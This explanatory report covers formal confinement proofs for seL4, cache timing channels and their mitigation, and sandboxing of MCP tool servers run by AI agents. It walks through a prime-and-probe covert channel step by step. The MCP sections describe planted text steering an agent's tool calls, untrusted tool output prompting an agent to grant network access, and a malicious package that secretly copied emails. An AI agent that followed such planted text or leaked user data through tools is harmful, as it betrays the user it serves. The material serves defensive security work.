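Each processor architecture needs its own version of the proofs. *Verification Status of Time Protection and Microkit-based OS Services* (Sison, 2024) reports that by October 2024 the security proofs covered 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V processors. In 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reported that Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the verification work, had completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. Proofcraft had already proved correctness and integrity for that architecture.

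The new proof had to account for registers that can keep their contents when the processor switches between programs. Barry (2026), who works at Proofcraft, names two kinds, floating-point registers and registers for virtual processors. If the calculator left the customer's income in a floating-point register and the kernel failed to clear or replace it, the vendor's program could read the income on its next turn. Murray and colleagues had warned in 2013 that if seL4 were moved to a processor with extra registers and the model omitted them, the proof might still succeed while the kernel leaked information through them.

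### What the customer still has to assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions on which the proofs depend. They leave several things for the customer to trust or check:

- **Timing.** The confidentiality proof covers leaks through the kernel's storage but not through timing. For example, the calculator might change how quickly the vendor's program can read memory by filling a cache that both use. Murray and colleagues also found that a program could make a system call just before its turn ended and so delay the next partition. Sison (2026) describes continuing work to add protection against timing channels to the proofs.
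- **Hardware.** The processor must behave as the formal model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it. The proofs also assume that the kernel manages caches and address-translation hardware correctly.
- **Boot code.** The proofs begin after the kernel has loaded and reached a consistent state. They leave out about 1,200 lines of code that run before then.
- **Assembly code.** The kernel includes about 340 lines of assembly on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for using the hardware directly.
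- **The kernel's use of memory.** The team proved conditions under which the kernel can rely on ordinary memory behaviour while it runs. The proof assistant cannot check that the list of conditions is complete, so human error remains possible.
- **Devices.** A device that can write directly to memory might overwrite the kernel. The system must exclude such devices or verify the drivers that control them.

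On some architectures, the customer no longer has to trust the compiler that turns the C code into machine instructions, because an automatic tool checks that the compiled kernel matches the C code. Sison's summary listed this check for 32-bit Arm and RISC-V but not for 64-bit Arm.

The partitions also need a correct initial setup. In a later overview of the project, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a tool for this. It sets up a system automatically and connects its initial state to the access-control proofs, but nobody can prove that the customer chose the right policy.

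Problems do occur in the parts of seL4 that the proofs don't cover. Version 17.0.0, which followed an audit of code outside the proofs' scope, fixed problems in unverified configurations. According to the release notice, some of the changes affected security, and the AI company Anthropic reported a number of the issues. A customer therefore has to check that the proofs cover the exact configuration in use. For example, the version for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks gained a proof of functional correctness on RISC-V in 2026, but functional correctness does not establish confidentiality.

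### What the proofs cost

Most of the effort went into showing that the C code follows the specification:

| Proof | Effort |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness, 2009 | About 25 person-years |
| Integrity and authority confinement, 2011 | About 10 person-months |
| Information flow, 2013 | About 51 person-months |

The two security proofs together took about five person-years, a fifth of the effort for the correctness proof. They took less effort because the teams proved the properties for the specification and used refinement to carry the results to the code. Sewell and colleagues estimated that proving integrity directly for the C code would have taken about another 25 person-years. Murray and colleagues thought a direct proof of information flow would have taken even longer.

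In the 2013 project, proving the information-flow property took about 26 person-months. Adding the new scheduler took two more, and making the specification more exact and repairing the proofs that depended on it took another 23.

AI systems can now do much of the work of writing proofs. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did this work with Theorem, a formal verification company. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, with around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

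The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many generated inputs and watch for crashes. An ordinary fuzz test can try only some of the possible inputs. The project turned the tests into specifications that cover every input up to a size limit, and Claude proved that the compiled programs met them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 tests and inputs under 64 megabytes. They establish that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. Like the seL4 proofs, they depend on a model of the environment, in this case a RISC-V processor running Linux.

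These proofs would help with the buffer overflows that worried Brunswick, a problem that confinement does not solve. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

But a program can leak data without crashing. A calculator that copied the customer's income to the vendor and then exited normally would satisfy the specification. One proof in the project went further and showed that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard, but that does not establish confidentiality either.

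Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are well suited to writing proofs because a checker rejects any invalid proof, so a model's mistakes do no harm. This applies to confinement proofs too, but checking a proof does not establish whether its theorem is the one the customer needs. The seL4 researchers had to decide which kinds of influence to forbid, which kernel features to give up, and which observations to include in the formal model, whereas a fuzz test already defines what counts as a failure.

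## Closing timing channels in shared hardware

The seL4 proofs do not cover timing, and the processor's cache causes many timing differences on a modern computer. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. It affects how long a program's calculations take, but not their results.

### Sending a bit through a cache

A cache stores data in lines, typically of 64 bytes, and groups the lines into sets. The data's address determines which set it can occupy. One common layout has 64 sets of eight lines each. If a program reads new data and the right set is full, the processor discards one of the eight lines to make room.

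Suppose the tax calculator and the vendor's program take turns on one processor. They share no memory and hold no capabilities for each other, but the vendor wrote both programs and chose set 5 in advance. They can exchange a bit in three steps:

1. The vendor's program reads eight lines of its own memory that belong in set 5, which fills the set.
2. The calculator takes its turn. To send a 1, it reads eight lines of its own memory that belong in set 5, pushing out the vendor's lines. To send a 0, it leaves the set alone.
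3. The vendor's program reads its eight lines again and times the reads. Slow reads mean that the lines are gone, so it records a 1. Fast reads mean a 0.

Researchers call this technique prime-and-probe. With ten cache sets, the calculator could in principle send the customer's income to the nearest thousand dollars in a single turn. Similar methods work on other parts of the processor that store traces of recent activity, such as the branch predictor, which predicts what a program will do next, and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which stores the locations of pages in memory.

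A program can leak secrets this way even if it wasn't written to. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2019) repeated an attack in which a spy program watches a cache while the encryption program GnuPG decrypts a file on another core (a separate processor on the same chip). GnuPG left a trace in one cache set each time it squared a number. A long gap between traces meant a one in the secret key, and a short gap meant a zero.

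### Why proofs without a clock miss this

In the EROS and seL4 models, a program that reads its own memory changes nothing that anyone else can observe, and the vendor's program has no clock. On a real machine, the vendor's program can time its reads and store the result, so the contents of its memory can depend on the customer's income.

Heiser, Klein and Murray write in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) that the seL4 verification "has no concept of time". Rushby's access rules would rule out a leak through the cache if the list of objects included the cache. But the instruction-set architecture, the specification that programmers and kernel designers rely on, mostly leaves caches out. It describes what each instruction does but not how long it takes.

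### Partition, flush and pad

Ge and colleagues proposed that the operating system provide "time protection", which prevents the activity of one group of programs from affecting the speed of another. Lipner's virtual clock would have hidden the delays from the vendor's program, whereas time protection lets the program keep an accurate clock and tries to remove the timing differences it could measure.

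The larger caches can be divided between partitions by colouring. A page's physical address determines which part of a large cache can hold it, and pages that compete for the same part have the same colour. A cache of size S, with w lines per set and pages of size P, has

S / (w × P) colours.

A second-level cache of 256 kilobytes with eight lines per set and four-kilobyte pages has 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colours. The kernel can give pages in four colours to the calculator and pages in the other four to the vendor, so that neither can evict the other's lines. A first-level cache of 32 kilobytes with the same layout has only one colour, so the kernel has to flush it between turns. The kernel also has to flush the TLB and the branch predictor.

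Programs that share a kernel can still communicate through the cache when their own memory is coloured, because system calls leave traces there. Ge and colleagues had a sender make one of three system calls or do nothing, while a receiver timed the cache sets that the kernel used. The channel carried 395 bits per second, even though the programs' own memory was fully coloured. Ge and colleagues therefore gave each partition its own copy of the kernel, in memory of that partition's colours. Making a copy requires a capability. It took 79 microseconds on an Intel processor, less than a third of the time Linux needed to start a process. The copies still share about 9.5 kilobytes of data, mostly for scheduling and interrupts.

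When the calculator's turn ends and the vendor's begins, the kernel does the following:

1. It takes a lock, which keeps other cores out of the kernel, and handles the timer interrupt that ended the turn.
2. It blocks device interrupts.
3. It switches to the vendor's kernel stack, and then to the vendor's program and copy of the kernel.
4. It releases the lock and unblocks the interrupts that belong to the vendor's partition.
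5. It flushes the first-level caches, the TLB and the branch predictor.
6. It reads all the data that the kernel copies share, to bring it into the cache.
7. It waits until a fixed time has passed since the timer interrupt.
8. It sets the timer for the next turn and starts the vendor's program.

If interrupts were not blocked, the calculator could send the vendor information by choosing when a device timer goes off during the vendor's turn. In a test on the Intel machine, this channel carried 0.9 bits per turn.

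The wait in step 7 hides how long the flush took. The processor has to copy every changed line back to memory before it can clear the data cache, so without the wait, the calculator could signal through the number of lines it changed. On an Arm processor, this channel carried 1.4 bits per turn until Ge and colleagues padded each switch to 62.5 microseconds. The padding also has to cover any system call that the calculator makes just before its turn ends. Murray and colleagues had identified such calls as a way to delay the next partition.

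### The 2019 measurements

Ge and colleagues tested their version of seL4 on an Intel Core i7-4770 and an older Arm chip with Cortex A9 cores. For each channel, they estimated the average information that a receiver could gain from one signal, in thousandths of a bit. They also shuffled the data to find out how large an estimate noise alone could produce, which appears in brackets:

| Hardware | Intel, before | Intel, after | Arm, before | Arm, after |
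|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| First-level instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch target buffer | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history buffer | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

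The Arm figures for the second-level cache come from the preprint *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018). An estimate above the number in brackets indicates a leak, unless the estimate is below one thousandth of a bit, which is too small for the method to resolve. By this test, time protection left one leak, through Intel's second-level cache. Colouring also stopped the attack on GnuPG. Measurements like these can find a leak but can't prove there are none.

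Ge and colleagues traced most of the remaining leak to the data prefetcher, a circuit that guesses which data a program will need and loads it early. Turning it off reduced the estimate to 6.4, against a noise limit of 4.1. They suspected that the rest came from the instruction prefetcher, which they could not turn off. The leak is small compared with the original 2,700, but the customer's income is a short secret. At 0.05 bits per signal, sending ten bits takes about 200 signals, or four seconds if each signal needs two turns of ten milliseconds.

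Time protection slowed a set of standard scientific programs, each with half the cache, by an average of only 3.4% on Intel and 1.1% on Arm. The worst slowdowns were 11% and 7%. Flushing every cache at each switch would have taken about 271 microseconds on the Intel chip instead of 30.

These figures look much better than Lipner predicted, but they exclude processor time wasted when a program has nothing to do in its turn.

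### What the hardware has to guarantee

A kernel can flush hardware state only if the processor provides a way to do it. The Intel chip had no instruction for clearing just the first-level caches, so Ge and colleagues cleared them indirectly, by reading a block of memory as large as the data cache and following a chain of jumps through another block. Intel doesn't document which cache lines the processor discards first, so this method relies on guesses. The group had also found that more recent Arm cores contained state that no instruction could clear, leaving fast channels that software could not close.

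Step 6 of the switch has a similar weakness. In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) found that reading the shared data does not put the cache into a known state, because the lines the processor discards to make room may depend on what the calculator did earlier. They concluded that no sequence of ordinary reads and writes can reliably reset a cache whose replacement rules are unknown.

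Ge and colleagues therefore called for a new contract between hardware and software, under which the operating system must be able to divide or flush every shared resource that affects timing. If programs use a resource at the same time, flushing doesn't help, so the system must be able to divide it. Buckley and colleagues made the requirements more precise. For example, the time a flush takes must have a known upper limit, and the time to access an address in a coloured cache must depend only on addresses that compete for the same space.

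RISC-V is an open instruction set, so researchers could add the missing operations themselves. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (Wistoff and Schneider, 2022) describes an instruction called `fence.t`, which clears all the hidden state in a core and takes the same time whatever ran before. On CVA6, a fairly simple core, it slowed programs by about 2%.

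Faster cores are harder to clear because they mix hidden state with data the program needs. They move a program's registers around among a larger number of physical ones and keep a table of where each register is. The table can affect timing, so the kernel needs to clear it, but clearing it would lose track of the program's data. Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024), in *fence.t.s*, solve this with a short routine in place of the single instruction:

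1. The kernel saves the registers in memory, and saves their location in a special register that the later steps don't clear.
2. It writes changed data from the first-level cache back to memory.
3. It clears the caches and branch predictors.
4. It executes a new instruction, `ff.clr`, which resets the core's remaining storage elements, including the table. The control registers keep their contents.
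5. It restores the program's registers from memory.
6. It waits until 15,000 clock cycles have passed.

Wistoff and colleagues tested this on OpenC910, a commercial core whose design is public, running on a programmable chip. They measured three channels, through the two first-level caches and the branch history table. All three were large before the change and undetectable after it. With a switch every ten million cycles, programs ran 1.0% slower on average. Padding accounts for at most 0.15%, so most of the slowdown presumably comes from starting each turn with empty caches. OpenC910 already had instructions for the other steps, and adding `ff.clr` made no notable difference to the chip's size or speed.

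### Turning time into storage

Proving anything about exact running times seems hopeless, because manufacturers don't publish enough detail to predict them. Heiser and colleagues argue that the proof doesn't need exact times. Let m be the hidden state of the hardware, and let v(m) be the part that can affect the speed of the running program. The time for its next step is then

f(v(m)),

where f is a fixed function that nobody has to know. If v(m) is the same in two runs, the step takes equally long in both. The proof therefore has to show that the calculator's secrets never reach v(m) during the vendor's turn, which is a question about storage.

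The timing of an ordinary instruction in the vendor's program depends on state that the kernel has flushed or on the vendor's own share of the cache. The timing of a system call also depends on the vendor's copy of the kernel and on a little shared data, which the kernel must always access in the same way. A switch between partitions is padded to take a fixed time.

Buckley and colleagues turned this argument into a machine-checked theorem. Their main difficulty was that nobody knows the exact order in which a processor reads and writes memory. They replaced the order with a set of "touched addresses", containing every address the kernel might use on behalf of the running partition. The proof covers every possible sequence of accesses within that set.

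The theorem is conditional. It says that no secrets reach the hardware state visible to the running partition, provided that three things hold:

- seL4's specification still guarantees confidentiality once it keeps track of touched addresses.
- Those addresses all lie in the running partition's own memory.
- Each switch flushes and pads correctly.

It also assumes hardware that satisfies the contract. Somebody still has to prove that seL4 meets the conditions.

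### The proof in September 2026

That work stopped when an Australian grant ran out. It restarted in 2025 with money from Germany's Cyberagentur, according to *Time Protection*, the Trustworthy Systems research group's project page. It was still unfinished when Sison (2026) reported on it in *Where are we with Time Protection?* at the seL4 Summit in Vancouver.

The specification was originally going to record each address as the kernel touched it. But recording an address changes the model's state, and many of the existing seL4 proofs rely on certain steps leaving that state unchanged. More than 685 breakages remained after the team had repaired some.

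The team now gives each partition a fixed set of addresses and aims to prove that no reference to a kernel object points outside that set. Sison reported that this proof was in progress for the abstract specification. Apart from this proof, the team had connected the specification to the 2023 theorem. The team was also extending the result to the C code. So no one has yet proved that the seL4 code prevents timing leaks, even for partitions that never communicate.

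### One-way links that leak backwards

In the tax example, the vendor has to send new tax tables to the calculator. They could share a page of memory that the vendor can write and the calculator can only read, but this would also let the calculator signal to the vendor. Reading the page can change which lines are in the second-level cache, and the vendor's program can detect the change the next time it uses the page. The calculator can therefore signal by reading or not reading, as it could with Fraser's file lock.

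A student in the group, Varun Sethu, tested several remedies in 2025:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| The kernel copies data between separate pages when it switches partitions | Closes the channel, but adds about 19–34% overhead per page |
| Shared pages get a colour of their own | Wastes cache, since a typical Arm board has only 16 colours |
| The kernel reads the shared pages to reset the cache | Still leaks if the shared area is too large, and nobody can verify it without knowing the replacement rules |

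Sison's group has since moved to a RISC-V system called Cheshire, whose last-level cache can be divided into parts of different sizes. The kernel can flush one part without flushing the others. In September 2026 the group was still adding the padding that such a flush needs.

Even a notification that carries no data can leak information back to its sender. When the vendor's program notifies the calculator, the kernel writes to the calculator's memory, and Buckley and colleagues point out that the time this takes depends on the calculator's state. Padding the call's duration is not enough, because the kernel's accesses also leave traces in the first-level cache, where the vendor's program can detect them before its turn ends.

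### Programs that run at the same time

Time protection relies on flushing shared hardware state between turns, which doesn't close channels between programs that run simultaneously. Many processors offer hyperthreading, which lets two programs use one core at once. Heiser and colleagues call it "fundamentally insecure" for programs that must not communicate. A system has to turn it off or give both of the core's hardware threads to the same partition.

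Separate cores still share the connections to memory. The calculator could send a 1 by using as much of the memory bus as it can, while the vendor's program on another core measures how much is left. Flushing can't help, because the bus stores nothing, and mainstream processors can't divide its capacity exactly. Intel's feature for limiting each core's share is only approximate. Ge and colleagues therefore assume that only one partition runs at any moment, even on a machine with many cores. They admit this is very restrictive for uses like confining JavaScript in a browser.

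On cloud machines that run different customers' programs side by side, the goal of closing timing channels is only to stop one program from spying on another without its cooperation, because a program designed to leak data can usually just send it over the network.

Time protection also does not cover power use, heat, sound or, by default, the time at which a program delivers its answer. If the calculator takes longer on some returns than others before it reports to the billing program, and the vendor can see when the bill arrives, the delay can carry information about the customer. Heiser and colleagues suggest delivering such messages at a fixed time. The kernel can enforce the delay, but someone has to choose a delay longer than the calculator could ever need.

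## Confining an AI agent's tools on the user's own machine

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, often by running other people's software. For example, an agent preparing a tax return may run a tax calculator from a vendor the user knows nothing about, on the computer that holds the user's income records. This is Lampson's problem, with the agent as the customer and the calculator as the service. One difference is that the vendor has no account on the machine, so the calculator can only leak data to the vendor over the network, either directly or with the help of another program.

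### How an agent calls a tool

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for messages between AI applications and other programs. According to MCP's *Architecture* (2026), the application the user runs is the host. It works with the language model, enforces security rules and creates a client for each tool server, a program that offers functions, called tools, to the agent.

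If the tax calculator is a tool server, a call follows the steps in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026):

1. The client asks the server what tools it has. The server returns a name, such as `calculate_tax`, a description in English and a list of the arguments that the tool takes.
2. The host passes this to the language model together with the user's request.
3. The model decides to use the tool and writes a call, perhaps with the location of the income file as an argument.
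4. The client sends the call to the server, which runs its code and returns a result.
5. The host gives the result to the model, which continues with the task.

The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that the application show the arguments before making it. A server can also describe how its tools behave, for example by marking one as read-only, but clients must not rely on these descriptions unless they trust the server.

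The client can start a server locally or contact one over the network. The Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) defines the local arrangement, in which the client launches the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server is an independent process that can serve many clients and often runs on somebody else's computer. The user can sandbox a server only if it runs on their own machine.

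MCP also uses the word "capability", but only for a feature that a client or server supports, and declaring one gives no access. A server may separately give the model an identifier for something like a half-finished return, to use in later calls. If the server knows who is calling, the identifier is, in the specification's words, "a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's rights each time. If it doesn't know, anyone who learns the identifier can use it, as with the capabilities made of secret bits that Boebert's attack exploits.

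### What an ordinary process can reach

A local server resembles `cat` in Miller and Shapiro's example, because it receives one descriptor for requests and another for answers. But the client normally starts it as an ordinary process, so it also has the user's ambient authority. The tax calculator can read the user's mail and login keys, delete files, start other programs and connect to any computer on the internet. It can do all this before the agent first calls `calculate_tax`, because its code runs as soon as the client launches it.

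*My Credentials, Please* (2026), a study of local servers, points out that asking the user to approve each call does not restrict which files the server's process can open. A user who approves a call that names one file has checked the message to the calculator, but the calculator can still open every other file. The protocol's rule that servers should not see into each other has a similar limit. The host can keep their messages apart, but two ordinary processes belonging to the same user can usually read each other's files.

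The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) warns that malicious local servers can run any command with the client's privileges. It recommends, but does not require, that clients start servers in a sandbox with little access to files or the network. A client that offers one-click installation must show the user the exact command and get approval.

Surveys of MCP servers suggest that users could not easily avoid servers that need broad access. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) examined servers' code and found that they frequently use files, the network, memory shared with other programs, and system functions such as starting a subprocess. Most of the paper's examples are innocent, such as indexing documents or fetching data from a website, but a dishonest tax calculator would request the same kinds of access.

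An honest server can also expose files. *My Credentials, Please* tested whether servers would return the contents of files that a tool didn't need for its job. In its scenario, an attacker plants text that the agent reads, and the text influences an argument in a later call. The server then opens the wrong file because it has the authority to do so. A server that could open only the income records could not return the contents of any other file.

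Trend Micro's *Using Containers to Secure Your MCP Infrastructure*, which draws on an analysis of 22,000 MCP repositories, reports that Playwright MCP gives every client access to system resources when run as a standalone server with HTTP enabled. Trend Micro describes this as more a feature than a vulnerability, which seems right, but it means the user has to confine the server.

### Operating-system sandboxes

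The least disruptive way to confine a local server is to have the operating system restrict its process and anything that process starts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes a sandbox that does this using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, but it is off by default and covers only shell commands. Anthropic states that local MCP servers run outside the sandbox with the user's full access, so turning it on would leave the tax calculator unconfined.

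Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* describes a separate sandbox runtime that can wrap a single MCP server. By default, it blocks the network and allows writing only to a few folders. The built-in sandbox lets commands read almost the whole disk by default, including files that contain passwords or keys. Somebody who wraps the calculator should therefore let it read the income records and the files it needs to run, but none of the user's other files.

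The runtime can also wrap the whole agent and its tools together, but then they all share one set of permissions. The agent has to connect to its language model provider, so the calculator could do so too. Wrapping each server separately avoids this.

*AgentBound* (2025) isolates existing servers without changing their code. It runs each server in a container, which gives it its own restricted view of files and the network but shares the host's kernel. A server starts with no privileges and comes with a manifest listing what it needs. It can access a resource only if the manifest lists it and the user allows it.

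The customer has to trust the kernel, the sandboxing software and the settings. Researchers have found flaws in sandboxes of every kind, and a sandbox may also fail to start. If a required package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, but an administrator can configure it to exit instead.

### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer and has its own kernel. Lightweight ones, called microVMs, include Firecracker and Docker Sandboxes. If the tax calculator took over the kernel inside its virtual machine, it would still have to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine on the real computer. Anthropic considers a dedicated virtual machine the strongest separation among the options it compares.

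A virtual machine's strong isolation helps only if the boundary is in the right place. Users commonly put the agent, its tools and the project files in one virtual machine, which protects the rest of the computer. But a calculator tool in that machine can still read the files and use the agent's network connections. Like the sandbox for Java applets, this arrangement protects the machine more than the data.

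To confine the calculator, the customer could run it in its own virtual machine, containing only the program and the income records, with no network connection. The customer would copy out the finished return and then delete the virtual machine, as the router manager in the seL4 example deletes an old router. The customer would have to trust the hypervisor, the hardware and the software that copies files in and out.

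### WebAssembly components

A WebAssembly program runs inside a program called a runtime and can affect the outside world only through functions that the runtime supplies. WASI is a standard set of such functions. As WASI's *Security* explains, a program under WASI has no ambient authority. In version 2 of the standard, each program, called a component, declares a separate import for each kind of access it needs, such as access to files, the network, environment variables or clocks. The host decides which imports to supply.

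Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025) presents a tool server that runs these components on behalf of an agent. Each component starts without access to files, the network or environment variables. Following the format in Microsoft's *Managing Permissions*, a policy for the tax calculator might be:

```yaml
permissions:
  storage:
    allow:
      - uri: "fs://taxes/income.csv"
        access: ["read"]
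      - uri: "fs://taxes/return/**"
        access: ["read", "write"]
```

The policy lists no network hosts, so the calculator cannot contact any.

The customer has to trust Wassette, the Wasmtime runtime inside it and the operating system underneath. The vendor has to do more work than with a container. Microsoft's *What is Wassette?* says that developers would need to rewrite existing MCP servers and that Microsoft is exploring AI tools to help. It also notes that MCP server documentation often tells users to run the servers directly with a package tool such as `npx`, which provides no confinement.

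### Lampson's leaks with the network closed

Suppose the customer confines the calculator in one of these three ways and gives it no network access. The customer has also installed a separately confined exchange-rate server from the same vendor, which is allowed to contact the vendor. The calculator can leak the income records by passing them to the exchange-rate server.

| Leak | Operating-system sandbox | Separate virtual machines | WebAssembly components |
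|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Data kept for the vendor's next call | Blocked if only the client can call the calculator | Blocked if only the client can call the calculator | Blocked if only Wassette can call the calculator |
| 1. Permanent file | Blocked if the exchange-rate server cannot read the calculator's folders | Blocked if the machines share no folder | Blocked if the components share no folder |
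| 2. Temporary file | Possible through a shared temporary folder | Blocked if the machines share no folder | Blocked if the components share no folder |
| 3. Message | Blocked if the sandbox also closes local connections between programs | Blocked if the machines have no link | Blocked without a network permission |
| 4. Bill | Blocked, because the calculator cannot send one | Blocked, because the calculator cannot send one | Blocked, because the calculator cannot send one |
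| 5. File lock | Possible on a file that both servers can open | Blocked if the machines share no folder | Blocked if the components share no folder |
| 6. System load | Remains | Remains | Remains |

A local server that communicates only through standard input and output resists leak 0 because the vendor cannot call it. The client can also stop the calculator after each return and start a fresh process. The July 2026 version of the standard removed sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a new process can handle the next request without inheriting anything from the old one.

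But restarting the calculator does not erase its files. It could store this year's income in its output folder and send those records out next year if the customer gives it network access to download new tax tables. The customer should empty the folder before adding a permission.

Temporary files are a problem in the sandbox runtime because its built-in writable folders include `/tmp/claude`. Two servers that the customer has otherwise separated may still share that folder unless the settings prevent it.

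None of the three methods closes the load channel, since even two virtual machines on one computer share a processor. WASI could deny the exchange-rate component a clock, which is similar to Lipner's proposal, but Wassette's permission types don't include clocks, and Microsoft's first demonstration component tells the time without any special permission. Withholding the clock would not close the channel anyway, because the vendor could time the component's messages from outside.

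### Import lists and the factory's hole check

A WASI component's import list serves much of the same purpose as the hole check in a KeyKOS factory. In WASI version 2, anyone can read the list in the component's binary before running the component. If the calculator imports only functions for reading files, it has no overt way to send the records out, whatever its code does. Like the EROS test, checking the import list can reject harmless programs.

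The WASI arrangement is simpler in one respect, because the vendor supplies only code and the host supplies all the access, as with Miller and Shapiro's sealed calculator.

The similarity is weaker when the calculator needs some access. A hole in KeyKOS was a key to a particular object, but an import specifies only a kind of access. A component that contacts the tax authority can have the same network import as one that contacts the vendor. Wassette's policy file lists the hosts a component may contact, so the customer has to check the policy as well as the component.

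The list of imports is also less informative in other versions of WASI. Programs for version 1 import one general set of functions, so their imports reveal little, although they can use only the files the host opened for them. In version 2, a program had to pass a network handle to each network operation. Version 3 instead grants network access to the component as a whole. The host still controls the grant, but the code shows less clearly where the component uses it.

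The biggest difference is that a user can add permissions to a Wassette component at any time, whereas a KeyKOS factory accepted no new holes after it was sealed. Microsoft recommends asking the agent in plain English to add a permission, and the agent then calls a tool named `grant-network-permission`. This is convenient, but the agent that controls the holes also reads the output of untrusted tools and may be steered by it. In Microsoft's demonstration the user confirms the grant, and the user's protection may depend entirely on that confirmation.

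### Allowed domains as holes

Most useful tools need the network, and a confined tool is most likely to leak data through that connection. Suppose the customer lets the tax calculator contact the vendor's website to download new tables. The calculator can use the same connection to upload the income records. At one megabit per second, a 100-kilobyte file uploads in less than a second.

The customer can avoid this hole by having a trusted program download the tables into a folder that the calculator can read but not change.

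A tool that can reach only well-known domains can still leak data, because a domain name identifies the company that runs a service, not the person who receives the data. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can create this risk. A vendor could open an account there and have the calculator upload the records to it. Microsoft's reference list of commonly needed domains includes GitHub, as well as `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.blob.core.windows.net`, which cover cloud storage that anyone can rent. Microsoft tells users to grant only the domains that a component needs, but the calculator may legitimately need one of these.

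Filtering the traffic is difficult. The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox checks the host name but by default does not decrypt connections to inspect their contents. Anthropic acknowledges that a program may also be able to disguise the host it is contacting. A stricter proxy could decrypt the traffic, but the calculator could still hide the records by encrypting them before sending them.

The sandbox has a better defence for passwords and access tokens. It can give a command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value in requests to hosts the user has chosen. The command can then use the password without having access to it. This doesn't work for the income records, because the calculator has to read the figures to calculate the tax.

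Microsoft argues that even if a malicious tool running under Wassette obtained sensitive data, an attacker would find it hard to extract that data. This is plausible if the tool has no network access. If the tool is allowed to contact a domain, the difficulty depends on whether the attacker can receive anything through that domain.

The `postmark-mcp` package shows how a tool can leak data through a service that it legitimately needs. It let agents send email through the Postmark service. Earlier versions worked as advertised, but in September 2025 Koi Security reported that a new version secretly blind-copied every email to an outside address. MCPowered's *MCP Security Best Practices* notes that it shipped as a normal package on npm, the main source of JavaScript packages.

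A sandbox that allowed connections only to Postmark's servers would not have stopped this leak, because the hidden copies went through the same service as the real emails. The versions with and without the leak could have had identical lists of imports and allowed domains. Showing the user each call's arguments would not have helped either, since the server added the extra recipient after receiving the call.

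Lampson's masking rule suggests a remedy in which a trusted program outside the sandbox holds the connection to Postmark and fills in the recipients the user approved, while the untrusted server supplies only the message text. The server could still hide data in the text, but only the approved recipients would get it.

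## Tool servers that someone else runs

The sandboxes described so far run on the customer's machine. Many tool servers run on their vendors' machines instead, and an agent contacts them over the network. If the tax calculator is one of these, the agent has to send the income records to the vendor's computer, where the customer cannot restrict what happens to them.

In Miller and Shapiro's 2003 example, a customer could confine a calculator made from a manufacturer's code, but a calculator that the manufacturer offered on a website would be an uncontrolled subject. They wrote that they "do not propose to confine information or authority given to uncontrolled subjects".

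### Why the customer cannot confine a remote server

To confine the calculator, the customer has to know which capabilities it started with and which it could obtain later. The EROS constructor provides this information, but the customer has nothing similar for a remote calculator. The vendor created it, and the customer sees only the messages it sends back.

The vendor also controls the kernel. Even if the vendor promises to run the calculator on seL4, in a partition connected only to the customer, it could start a different kernel or attach a device that reads the computer's memory. The trusted computing base therefore includes the vendor, which is the party the customer is worried about.

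As with any uncontrolled subject, the customer can grant the calculator access to something and later revoke it, but cannot remove the connections the calculator already has. Removing those requires the program's owner to accept terms of entry, which Miller and Shapiro compare to asking visitors to leave their phones at the door. The tax vendor would have to supply code that runs in an environment the customer has set up, which is possible with a local tool server.

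### What an authorization token limits

An authorization token is a loan of this kind. Suppose the remote calculator needs the customer's bank statements. The bank can issue a token, which is a string that the calculator sends with each request, and limit it to reading one account for one hour. The calculator cannot use the token to read the customer's other accounts, to make a payment, or to do anything after the hour ends.

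Once the calculator has downloaded the statements, though, the token doesn't limit what the vendor does with them. Cancelling the token stops further downloads but doesn't delete the vendor's copies. If the agent puts the income records directly into a call, the calculator gets them without a token.

### Sending less

The customer cannot control the data after sending it, so one substitute for confinement is to send less. The client can redact details that the calculator doesn't need, such as the customer's name and address, and restore them when the finished return arrives. The vendor still receives the amounts. An income given to the cent may identify the customer if the vendor has another record of the same figure, but rounding it can make the tax wrong.

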